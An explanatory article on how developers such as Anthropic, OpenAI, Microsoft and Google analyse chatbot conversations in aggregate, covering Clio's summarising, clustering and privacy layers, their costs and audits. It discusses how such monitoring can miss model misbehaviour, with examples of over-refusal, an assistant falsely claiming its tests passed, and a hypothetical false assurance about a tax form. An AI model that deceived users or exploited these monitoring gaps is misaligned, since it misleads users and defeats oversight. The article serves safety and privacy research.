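# Privacy-preserving aggregate analysis of AI conversations as a safety research tool

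## Why AI developers study conversations in aggregate

Aggregate analysis of AI conversations lets analysts study many chats at once without reading them individually. Typically, a language model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only each group's name and size. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the best-known system, Clio, in December 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use related methods to study their own chat logs. Most of this work examines what people use chatbots for, but it also matters to AI safety because the logs record how the models behaved with real users.

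Developers test their models before release with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and with red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to provoke harmful output. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods "can only test for issues we think to look for". Anthropic faced this limit in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company had mapped the risks and red-teamed the model, but it did not believe it could foresee every way the new ability might go wrong. After the launch, it ran Clio, the analysis tool described in the paper, on a large sample of computer-use conversations to look for harms that nobody had listed.

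This kind of search uses transcripts, the full records of what users and the model wrote to each other. Developers hold enormous numbers of them.

### Why not just read the transcripts?

Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why developers have struggled to learn from conversation records or share what they learn: user privacy, the burden on human reviewers, commercial secrecy and the volume of conversations.

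Privacy comes first because people share sensitive information with chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47.0% of survey respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35.3% for personal finances, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance, despite having clear reservations about chatbot privacy. Software can remove much of the personally identifying information people disclose, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. But a chat that mentions a diagnosis, an employer and a small town may still identify its author without a name.

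Reading other people's chats is also bad work. It is repetitive, and some of the content is distressing.

There are also too many conversations for people to read them all. By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Reading one day's messages in a day would take some 870,000 people, each working eight hours and spending ten seconds on each message. Using a language model is much cheaper. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

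The remaining obstacle is commercial secrecy. Competitors can learn from usage data who a company's customers are and what they want, so the company has a reason to withhold it even when publication would serve the public. Aggregation does not remove that reason, because the totals are useful to competitors too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their own list of Claude's most common uses, which Anthropic published, might help rivals. Companies still decide what to release, and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of their usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it," as quoted by Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*.

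### Misbehavior and misuse

A transcript can show misuse, where a user tries to get the model to do something prohibited. It can also show model misbehavior, where the model harms, deceives or works against the user, or acts against the developer's intentions.

*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's launch post for the tool of that name, describes a network of automated accounts that the company found in late September 2024. The accounts were using similar prompts to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and a reviewer who opened one would have seen a harmless request for keywords. The pattern appeared only when Clio compared the conversations. Staff then investigated the accounts and removed them.

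Published examples of misbehavior are harder to find, and milder. One is over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request. Willison (2024), in *Clio*, quotes a member of the Clio team explaining that they could find groups of conversations with high refusal rates, see that some of the refusals were plainly unwarranted, and hire people to write new training data on those topics. An unwarranted refusal counts as misbehavior because it works against the user and the developer's intentions, but it is much less serious than the cases that worry safety researchers most, such as a coding assistant claiming its tests passed when it never ran them.

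Misuse usually appears in the user's requests, while misbehavior appears in the model's replies, where a reader who can't check a false statement can mistake it for a true one. A pipeline that sorts requests well may therefore be poor at catching bad replies.

Most published applications have concerned ordinary usage or misuse. Anthropic used Clio to track the kinds of work people bring to Claude. The study began with around a million conversations from seven days and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, and elections or voting in about 0.51%. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, and requests that violated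 Anthropic's election policies made up about 0.002%. These percentages measure what users asked, not how often Claude's answers about an election were wrong or slanted.

### Classifiers, embeddings and clusters

There are two basic ways to turn transcripts into numbers. One is to choose categories in advance and have a classifier sort each transcript into them. A classifier can be a small special-purpose program, but in this field it is often a general language model prompted with the list of categories.

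Classifiers can miss real cases or flag harmless ones, and researchers measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose that 0.002% of a sample of 250,000 conversations, or five conversations, break the election rules. A classifier that catches four of them has a recall of 80%. If it also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless conversations, it produces 25 false alarms, so only 4 of its 29 flags are correct, a precision of about 14%. At the same error rates, false alarms outnumber real cases by more when the behavior is rarer, as serious misbehavior hopefully is.

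The other way is to derive the categories from the data. A model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For example, a question about a broken web animation and a complaint that a button won't slide into place would have similar embeddings, even though they share few words. Software then groups summaries with similar embeddings into clusters, and a language model labels each cluster.

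Clustering is well suited to finding problems that nobody foresaw, because analysts do not have to name them first. The groups Clio found in Claude's traffic included dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry". An analyst would be unlikely to list all three beforehand. However, the groups are only as good as the summaries they are based on, and analysts cannot open the conversations to check whether a label fits.

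### Where the method came from

Anthropic compares Clio to Google Trends, the public tool that charts how often people search for something without showing who searched. The comparison works for privacy but fits less well for search, because people using Google Trends generally start with a term to look up, while Clio is meant to help analysts who don't yet know what to look for.

The technique predates Clio. Researchers have worked on topic modeling, the automatic sorting of documents by subject, for over thirty years, and in 2024 several groups were already combining it with language models. Tamkin and colleagues count among their closest predecessors LLooM, a tool by Michelle Lam and colleagues that extracts high-level concepts from unstructured text, and TnT-LLM, a text-mining system by Mengting Wan and colleagues. They also cite a study that sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's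 Bing Copilot into 25 broad categories of use. They describe the core technologies as not fundamentally new, but claim the first large-scale look at the uses and misuses of a major AI assistant, with privacy protections at several stages. Their main published sample was a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, over 10% of which were about building web and mobile applications.

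By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights. That month it reported on a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. The researchers wrote questions, called facets, for Claude to answer about every conversation. Examples in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) include "what task is the user working on?" and "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" The second question is about the model's conduct, so the method isn't restricted to studying usage. The shortage of published work on misbehavior therefore reflects what people have chosen to ask as well as what is hard to detect.

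### WildChat, the public test bed

Errors in an analysis pipeline are hard to detect when nobody may read the conversations it processes. Developers partly address this by using WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations that anyone can read. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats collected. The first release held about a million conversations. A later one, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 9, 2023 to July 31, 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used the 37,845 conversations tagged as Australian. Each record includes details such as the time, the language, the country and a scrambled version of the user's internet address. The creators removed personal information where they detected it, and one version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

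Anthropic had its outside partners try their facets on WildChat before it used any Claude data. This helped, but WildChat differs from Claude's traffic. It leans toward casual and creative use, and Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in it. Some facets that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude conversations. A good result on WildChat is evidence that a facet can work, but weaker evidence that it will work on private Claude conversations.

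### How other developers study their logs

OpenAI relies mainly on classifiers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), its large study of consumer use, sorted messages with an automated pipeline and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The researchers read no user messages. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while Harvard's summary of the paper gives approximately 1.1 million and adds that the team removed personally identifying information before classification. An earlier study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), came closer to a safety question. OpenAI researchers ran classifiers over the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, again without human review, and linked the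 results to those users' survey answers.

Microsoft has published analyses of conversations with two products. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with its consumer chatbot from January to September 2025 and found that health was the leading topic on mobile phones at every hour of the day. According to a post of the same title by Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025), the system extracts only a summary of each conversation and infers topic and intent from it. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified about 5.5 million sessions with the workplace version in an "eyes-off" environment, where no person could open the raw data. They built some of their categories by running TnT-LLM on WildChat, and they released only figures that covered at least five users from five customer organizations.

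Google has two approaches, of which ATLAS is closer to Clio. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) summarized and clustered nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, then matched the clusters to official lists of occupations and household activities. They discarded any cluster with fewer than 10 users. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built the second approach around differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one record's data can change the probability of any output. Two of Urania's developers, Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, criticize Clio for relying on a language model to leave out private details, because that protection is hard to state formally and may not hold as models change. Google has since used Urania on real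 traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images without looking at any images or individual prompts.

The choice between these designs matters for safety. A fixed list of work tasks has no category for replies that mislead the user, and a classifier can only count behaviors that someone thought to define, the same limit that made testing before release insufficient. Clustering is better able to reveal behaviors nobody anticipated. But Tamkin and colleagues concede that even Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent, and its privacy protections are part of the reason. A rule that drops small groups to protect the people in them will also drop a small group of serious failures, and a summary that omits identifying details may omit the one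 that showed the model was lying. Anyone using such a pipeline for safety research therefore needs to know what misbehavior it can reveal and what it hides by design.

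## How a pipeline turns transcripts into labelled clusters

In Clio's first stage, a small model reads each conversation and summarizes it in a sentence or two. The later stages work on those summaries, then on names for groups of summaries, and finally on names for groups of groups. If the model in the conversation did something wrong, an analyst can find out only if the summary mentions it. Tamkin and colleagues published their prompts and most of their settings, so an outsider can follow a conversation through the process and see where such a fact would be lost.

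### Choosing the conversations

Tamkin and colleagues first drew a random sample of stored conversations, in one of two ways. In some studies they sampled the model's replies, kept only the latest if they had drawn several from one conversation, and gave Clio the transcript up to and including that reply. In other studies they sampled whole conversations and gave Clio everything up to the most recent turn.

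Sampling by reply favors long conversations. Suppose 90 of every 100 conversations contain two model replies and the other ten contain twenty. The long ones are 10% of conversations but hold 200 of the 380 replies, so they would make up about 53% of a small sample drawn by reply. A topic that came up only in long conversations would look about five times as common as it is. This could be useful when searching for misbehavior, since a long conversation gives the model more chances to go wrong, but the resulting percentages are no longer shares of all conversations. Sampling by reply also leaves out everything after the sampled reply. If the second reply is sampled, the analysis will miss a false claim in the third.

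Anthropic sampled conversations directly for its study of a million Claude.ai conversations, but sampled by reply for its comparison of languages, which used about 2.3 million conversations. Percentages from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

Neither method counts people. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the public dataset, reports 1,009,245 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. That is about five per address, and heavy users presumably had far more.

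An analyst who wants only part of the sample can add a screener, a yes/no question that a model answers about each transcript. Only conversations that get a "yes" go on to the next stage. Clio used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, for this. Before the 2024 US election, the screener's question was whether a conversation related to US politics, voting or the election at all, "even if only loosely". The loose wording favors recall over precision, which makes sense because clustering will probably separate out the irrelevant conversations that get through, whereas relevant ones that are screened out are lost to the analysis.

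Screeners can also filter conversations for a single question. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of the three outside studies in Anthropic's pilot, covered 249,834 Claude.ai conversations and used screeners for eight of its 15 main facets. The screener for questions about learning let through 70.0% of conversations, and the one for opinions about AI and jobs let through 6.8%.

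One of their screeners can be given a rough check against a separate facet. The screener selected conversations about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts with legal liability, and let through 7.8% of the sample. The facet sorted every conversation by how much was at stake. It labelled 34% as having no task to assess and 12% of the rest as high-stakes, or about 7.9% of the whole sample. The close match is reassuring, but the two prompts may not have picked the same conversations, and similar prompts may lead a model to make the same mistakes.

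### Summarizing each conversation

For each facet, a model receives the transcript and one question, and returns a short text, a category or a number. Ordinary software can compute some facets without a model, such as the number of turns in a conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues instructed Claude 3 Haiku to answer Clio's open-ended facets in English, in at most two sentences, without assuming good or bad faith and without including personal information or any proper nouns. They also wrote the opening of each answer for the model to complete, a technique called prefilling. For the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", they began the answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". This opening makes the model less likely to describe what the assistant did in response.

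The prompt also included an instruction to avoid mentioning Claude or the chatbot, apparently to keep answers short. Summaries could still record the assistant's behavior, as two of the prompt's sample answers did. In one, the user needs several attempts to get the right advice about a dishwasher, and in the other, the AI system refuses a request about anthrax. But most of the instructions steered summaries toward the user's side of the conversation.

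Facets whose answer is a number or a fixed category use a shorter prompt, without the rules about length and names. For one such facet, Claude rated how concerning each conversation was "from a safety perspective", from 1 for a friendly chat about books to 5 for explicit threats of violence.

Each question gets its own prompt, so analysts can ask several questions about the same conversations and compare the answers. For example, they can check whether requests in Japanese differ from requests in Spanish. They can't compare conversations on anything they didn't ask about.

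### Grouping the summaries

The next step turns each open-ended answer into an embedding. Clio used all-mpnet-base-v2, a publicly available model whose embeddings have 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. The embedding model receives only the summary. If two people ask how to treat a burn, and Claude answers one well and the other dangerously, the two conversations may have nearly the same summary and so nearly the same position.

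Clio then groups the positions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centers that make this total as small as possible:

`J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²`

Here xᵢ is the position of the i-th summary, c(xᵢ) is the center of the cluster that contains it, and the bars stand for the distance between them. J is the sum of the squared distances from each summary to its cluster's center. The usual procedure starts with k provisional centers and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its summaries, reassigns the summaries, and repeats until nothing changes. The result may not be the best grouping, and different starting centers can lead to different results.

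K-means assigns every summary to a cluster, even one that isn't much like the others. For example, if five summaries lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10 and k is 2, the best grouping is {1, 2, 5} and {9, 10}, with a J of about 9.2. Moving the 5 to the other cluster raises J to 14.5. With k set to 3, the 5 gets its own cluster and J falls to 1. A higher k helps separate unusual conversations, but it also makes clusters smaller, and Clio may have to drop small clusters to protect privacy.

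Tamkin and colleagues adjust k, the number of clusters, to the size of the dataset and sometimes use many thousands. They don't publish the values, because people running a coordinated campaign could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though conversations form a continuum rather than separate clumps.

Conversations vary along a continuum, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. Anthropic warned its outside partners that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that small changes in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic among several clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. A chat that begins with a cover letter and ends with a question about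 chest pain might count only as help with a cover letter.

### Naming the clusters

To describe and name each cluster, Clio gives a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its center. The model returns a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words.

The outside summaries are there to keep the name specific. Given only a set of requests to fix loops in Python, a model might name the cluster "Help with programming", which would also fit hundreds of other clusters. If the model is also given nearby requests about databases and web pages, it is more likely to mention loops.

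This procedure favors whatever most of the conversations have in common. If ten summaries in a cluster of 1,000 conversations mention a serious failure by the model, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten will be among the 50 summaries drawn from inside the cluster. Even if one is, under the prompt's instructions, the name should reflect most of the statements "rather than reflecting only one or two". This is a sensible rule for a label, but an analyst can't take a harmless name as evidence that everything in the cluster was harmless.

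In research use, Clio also drops clusters below the minimum size, and a model called the privacy auditor scores cluster names and descriptions for identifying details before analysts see them.

### Building the hierarchy

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to read through. Clio therefore arranges them in a tree, with a few broad categories at the top and the original groups, called base clusters, at the bottom. It builds each new level as follows:

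1. The embedding model converts the name and description of every existing cluster into a position, and k-means sorts the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40. The full list might be too long for Claude to read at once.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighborhood, so that topics on a border aren't missed or counted twice.
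3. Claude merges proposals that overlap between neighborhoods.
4. Claude assigns each existing cluster to the broader category that fits it best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, because a model may favor options in certain positions.
5. Claude renames each broader category to match the clusters it actually received.

Tamkin and colleagues set the target size of each level with this rule:

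`n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))`

In the formula, n_l is the number of clusters at level l, n_(l−1) is the number at the level below, n_base and n_top are the numbers at the bottom and top, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the right-hand side is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so each level has a tenth as many clusters as the one below it (1,000, 100 and 10). With four levels the ratio would be about 0.215, giving 1,000, 215, 46 and 10. These numbers are only targets, because the prompts let Claude return anything from half to one and a half times the number requested. The middle level of a three-level tree could therefore have between 50 and 150 clusters.

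From the second level up, Claude works only from cluster names and descriptions. It never goes back to the summaries, let alone the transcripts.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the effect with conversations from WildChat. In one, a player of Jailbreak, a game on Roblox, asks about matches between crews, or teams of players.

| Stage | What it contains | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Why would my crew want ranked three-a-side matches while the top crews are online, compared with when they are offline? No generic answers about improving our skills. | |
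| Summary | A request for reasons the crew might want ranked matches against top crews, beyond generic skill improvement | Roblox, the comparison with offline times, and the user's sarcastic tone |
| Base cluster | "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings" | The game, the crew and the question |
| Middle cluster | "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies" | The focus on players who want advice |
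| Top cluster | "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment" | Competition, and any mention of games |

The summary slightly changes the user's question, from why the timing mattered to why someone would play strong opponents at all. It also keeps the name "Jailbreak", although the prompt prohibits proper nouns. The top level groups the conversation with requests for film reviews as well as other questions about games.

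None of the stages records how good the answer was. The facet covered only what the user wanted, so even a perfect summary would leave it out.

Analysts can explore the finished tree as a list or a two-dimensional map, and can color the map by another facet, such as whether Claude refused. If that facet measures the model's behavior, the map can reveal something about the model even though the pipeline groups conversations by what users want.

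### What a run cost in 2024

The estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations uses 2024 prices. Tamkin and colleagues assumed an average transcript of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a 300-token prompt and a 100-token summary. Claude 3 Haiku would read 130 million tokens at $0.25 per million and write 10 million at $1.25 per million, for a total of $45.00. They added $3.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each, and $0.06 for the hierarchy.

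The last two figures look too low. The naming estimate allows 1,000 tokens of input per cluster, but 100 summaries of 100 tokens each come to 10,000. Correcting this adds $27. The hierarchy needs at least one prompt per base cluster, each listing about 100 possible parents. That would take around a million tokens and cost about $3. The total is then closer to $79, which is still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

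This covers only one open-ended facet. If each prompt contains one question, the pipeline may have to process each transcript once per facet, or up to 15 times in a study with 15 facets.

In the original estimate, reading the transcripts accounts for 92% of the cost, which probably explains why Anthropic used a small model for it. But this is also the only stage at which a model could detect a false reply from Claude, because the more capable model receives only summaries.

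### Discovery and measurement

Open-ended facets, whose answers Clio clusters, are suited to discovery, while categorical facets are suited to measurement because the options are the same for every conversation and software only has to count the results.

Shao and colleagues used both kinds of facet to study friction, which they defined as anything that slowed a user's progress toward a goal. They first used an open-ended facet to ask what went wrong. They began the answer with "The friction occurs when" and asked for three levels of clusters, with about five categories at the top. Anthropic Insights returned 97 base clusters in six groups. The researchers then used a categorical facet to classify the friction as productive, unproductive, mixed or impossible to assess, which gave a total for each. The clusters suggest what kinds of trouble people run into, and the totals provide an estimate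 of how often the trouble led to something useful.

Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a behavior is. If Claude describes the same behavior in three different ways, it may end up in three medium-sized clusters instead of one large one. Anthropic Insights also merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use categorical facets to estimate how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, used ratings to estimate what share of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations showed signs of disempowering the user.

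A weakness of categorical facets is that the results depend on how the researcher defines the options. Anthropic explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in categories that misrepresent them. Shao and colleagues revised their prompts until Claude's labels matched their own on small samples from WildChat. They also lengthened three rating scales from five points to six, because a five-point scale has a middle value that a model can choose by default.

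They then tested whether each categorical facet separated conversations from one another, using a measure called normalized entropy:

`H_norm = H / log K`

K is the number of categories, and H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the conversations are spread among them. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Four of the reported facets scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so they don't give almost every conversation the same label. The score doesn't measure accuracy, because a facet that assigned labels at random would score close to 1.

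Facets for the rarest kinds of misbehavior would score low on this test even if the labels were perfect. If a model deceived one user in 10,000, a correctly labelled yes/no facet for deception would have a normalized entropy of about 0.001. A researcher who took low entropy as a sign of a bad facet might discard one that worked.

For safety research, it makes sense to use the two kinds of facet in turn. An open-ended facet might reveal an unexpected behavior, which researchers could then define and count with a categorical one. However, an open-ended facet can only find surprises within the subject of its question, so one that asks what users want may reveal unexpected requests but not unexpected replies.

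### A false reassurance about a tax form

Suppose a self-employed woman pastes her tax form into a chat and asks whether it is ready to send. The form has four sections, but she has copied only the first two by mistake. The model replies that it has checked the whole form and everything is in order. She thanks it and leaves.

A facet about the user's task would produce a summary such as "The task is to check a tax form before filing." Clio might put the conversation in a cluster called "Help people prepare and review tax returns", under a broader category for personal finance. The summary and grouping would be correct, and an analyst would see another case of tax help.

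Other facets about the user or the topic would probably miss the problem too. A facet for her mood would show that she was satisfied. The 1-to-5 safety rating would presumably be 1, since the conversation contains no threats and nothing about self-harm or crime. The friction screener used by Shao and colleagues has a better chance of catching the problem, because its definition includes incorrect outputs. But it is worded as friction "between the user and Claude", and none is visible here. If the result is "no", the conversation never reaches the four facets about friction.

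Only a facet about the assistant's conduct could expose the fault. It could be the categorical question "Does the assistant claim to have checked something it could not have seen?", with the options "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". A model that compared the reply with the pasted text could detect that two sections were missing and answer "yes". Anthropic Insights can also cross-tabulate facets, which means counting how the answers to one are distributed within the clusters of another. If these false claims were common enough to clear the privacy thresholds, researchers could check whether they were more common in tax help than in, say, proofreading.

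An open-ended question could also work, and researchers wouldn't need to have thought of this particular failure to ask it. They might ask what, if anything, the assistant told the user without good grounds. They would need to allow "nothing" as an answer. Anthropic warns that Claude will otherwise find some fault in every conversation.

The answer to either question still depends on the model that reads the transcript. In this example, a close reading of the conversation shows that half the form is missing. Suppose instead that she had pasted the whole form and the assistant had wrongly approved a deduction. Nothing in the transcript would reveal the error, so the model answering the facet could detect it only if it had learned the tax rule. If it hadn't, it would record the false reassurance as good advice.

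## How the privacy layers work and how well they hold

A user who pastes a tax form into a chat reveals a name, an address and an income, far more than a study of AI use requires. Clio has four layers of protection to keep such details from analysts. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person, a small number of people or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 or a business of 15. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free-text descriptions. Instead, they combine imperfect layers and test the output.

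### The four layers

Suppose the woman keeps bees on a small island and mentions both facts while asking about her taxes.

1. The model that summarizes her conversation has instructions to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. Her summary might say that the task is to check a beekeeper's tax form.
2. Clio keeps a cluster only if it contains enough conversations and enough distinct accounts. Both counts matter, because a single beekeeper could have 200 conversations about her taxes.
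3. The model that names and describes the cluster should also leave out private information. It might call this one "Help self-employed people prepare tax returns".
4. Another model, the privacy auditor, reads each cluster's name and description and scores them from 1 to 5. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2.

Only the second layer works without a model's judgment. It does, however, assume that different accounts belong to different people.

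Tamkin and colleagues describe the third layer as an instruction to the labelling model, but the labelling prompt they published contains no such instruction. It may belong in the prompt's slot for extra criteria, which vary by facet. The rest of the prompt works against such an instruction by calling for specific descriptions, including of harmful or sensitive topics.

### What the auditor counts as private

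The auditor in the 2024 system was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt that defined the scale and gave a dozen scored examples. It had to write a justification before giving a score.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could identify one person or a few people | A named man wants help with an argument with his girlfriend, who is also named |
| 2 | Could identify a particular organization or community | A user wants a jingle for a new company and gives its name |
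| 3 | Narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people | A user invites relatives to visit in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Could identify someone only with a lot of extra context | A user wants recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Identifies nobody | A user wants an analogy for two data types in Python |

The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is. One example in the prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5, because nothing in it identifies a particular person. This makes sense for most purposes. If hundreds of people had such conversations, a label describing the conversations wouldn't expose any of those people, and safety researchers would want to see it. But the scale also gives the auditor no basis for marking down a label because it contains a diagnosis, even if a reader could work out whose it is.

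### The 2024 test

Tamkin and colleagues used the auditor to score a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages. (A table in their paper puts the sample at 25,000.) About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. About 1.5% of the first layer's summaries did. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The weakness of this test is that it relies on the auditor to detect private information, so any kind the auditor fails to recognize counts as absent at every stage.

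Tamkin and colleagues therefore tested the auditor too. They used 607 privacy-preserving descriptions of real clusters and made another 630 by inserting fictional private details into such descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 descriptions correctly. Even if all of its roughly 25 mistakes were missed leaks, it caught about 96% of the altered descriptions. That is a good result for the kinds of details they inserted, such as names, addresses and financial information, but it is weaker evidence that the auditor would catch descriptions that identify someone without containing an obvious identifier.

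Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, cites extensive testing to validate that Clio's research outputs "contain no identifiable private information". This goes further than the published test, which shows only that the outputs contained none that the auditor could recognize.

### When several layers fail together

Four layers are much safer than one only if they fail on different things. Suppose each of the three model-based layers misses 10% of private details. If their mistakes are unrelated, one detail in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If they all miss the same details, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

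Failures in Clio's privacy layers are probably partly correlated. Claude models do all three jobs, so the auditor may well miss the same private details as the summarizer. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures could let private information through, and say they will keep auditing the system and move it to newer Claude models. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but the summarizer and auditor may still make the same ones.

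Combinations of ordinary facts are a likely weak spot. According to a well-known estimate from 2000, ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Krčo, Yao and colleagues tested how well 12 tools remove such clues from text in *RAT-Bench* (2026). They generated synthetic texts from personal details in US census data, ran the tools on them, and had a language model try to recover the details. A person counted as reidentified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or a set of facts that fewer than five Americans were likely to share.

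The risk of reidentification was 44% when the texts stated the details in a standard form, and 69% when they used unusual forms. Most tools did little about details that a text only implied. Tools built on language models generally did better than older software, but none eliminated the risk. These percentages don't apply to Clio, because the tools mostly edit parts of a text and keep the rest, while Clio reduces a whole conversation to a sentence or two. The kind of mistake is still relevant, because details that are harmless separately, such as "beekeeper" and "small island", may together describe only one person.

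### Wording that survives

Distinctive phrases can also identify people. Clio's models paraphrase everything, but *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests a pipeline that quotes conversations instead. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable strings, including made-up email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

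Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, so any one user's risk was small. But those leaks were spread across 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings (96.2%), so almost every cluster description exposed someone.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran software that deletes email addresses, phone numbers and similar text from the descriptions. The leaks fell to zero, but 41% of the clusters were lost. The software also searched for strings that resembled the planted ones, which makes the result less impressive. Mehta applied both measures at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the deletions probably removed most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, and a description that quotes users can leak one however large the cluster is.

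The 96.2% figure is not an estimate of Clio's leak rate, because Clio doesn't quote users. But outside experts found a milder version of the problem when they examined Anthropic's data.

### The Imperial College audit

In 2026, Anthropic was preparing to publish clusters from its pilot with outside researchers. It hoped to expand the program and wanted to verify that its privacy protections had worked, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). It asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which looks for weaknesses in such systems mainly by acting as an attacker, to try to identify someone from the clusters. The lab had two weeks and up to $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

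It also received a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers a system should withstand and what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic later published an updated version, which lists four harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude, or to something they discussed with it
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning such a fact about the members of a small group, such as one local congregation
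- linking an organization to something it hasn't made public, such as a product plan

The attacker in this threat model is a competent outsider with the best available AI models, all the published data and full knowledge of the method. They can also search news archives, social media and public records. They can succeed without narrowing a cluster down to one person. In Anthropic's example, an attacker tracing a cluster to twenty real people is much worse if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming.

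The threat model treats a leak of information as a problem only if it leads to one of the four harms. For example, if a table reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, a reader can work out that the last one showed high frustration, even though Anthropic withheld that number. This doesn't count as a harm in itself.

The lab failed to reidentify any user and found no violation of the threat model. It did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project. When many people use the same software tool, the description of their cluster can repeat phrases unique to that tool. Anthropic left the cluster in the release because the link didn't reveal who the users were. It also thinks a private tool is very unlikely to be identified this way, since many unrelated people would have to be using it.

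Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies, which will also hide more of the rare behavior. It will change how Claude writes descriptions so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases, and will itself run the lab's linking method on future releases.

This is better evidence than the 2024 test, because capable people tried to break the protections on real data and did not rely on the auditor's scores. But the work lasted only two weeks, and the public account of it comes from Anthropic. The lab also examined finished clusters and could not influence what went into them. Other researchers have shown that such influence can matter.

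### An attacker who plants conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies an attacker who adds conversations to the data. Peter Kairouz, of Google Research, also helped develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

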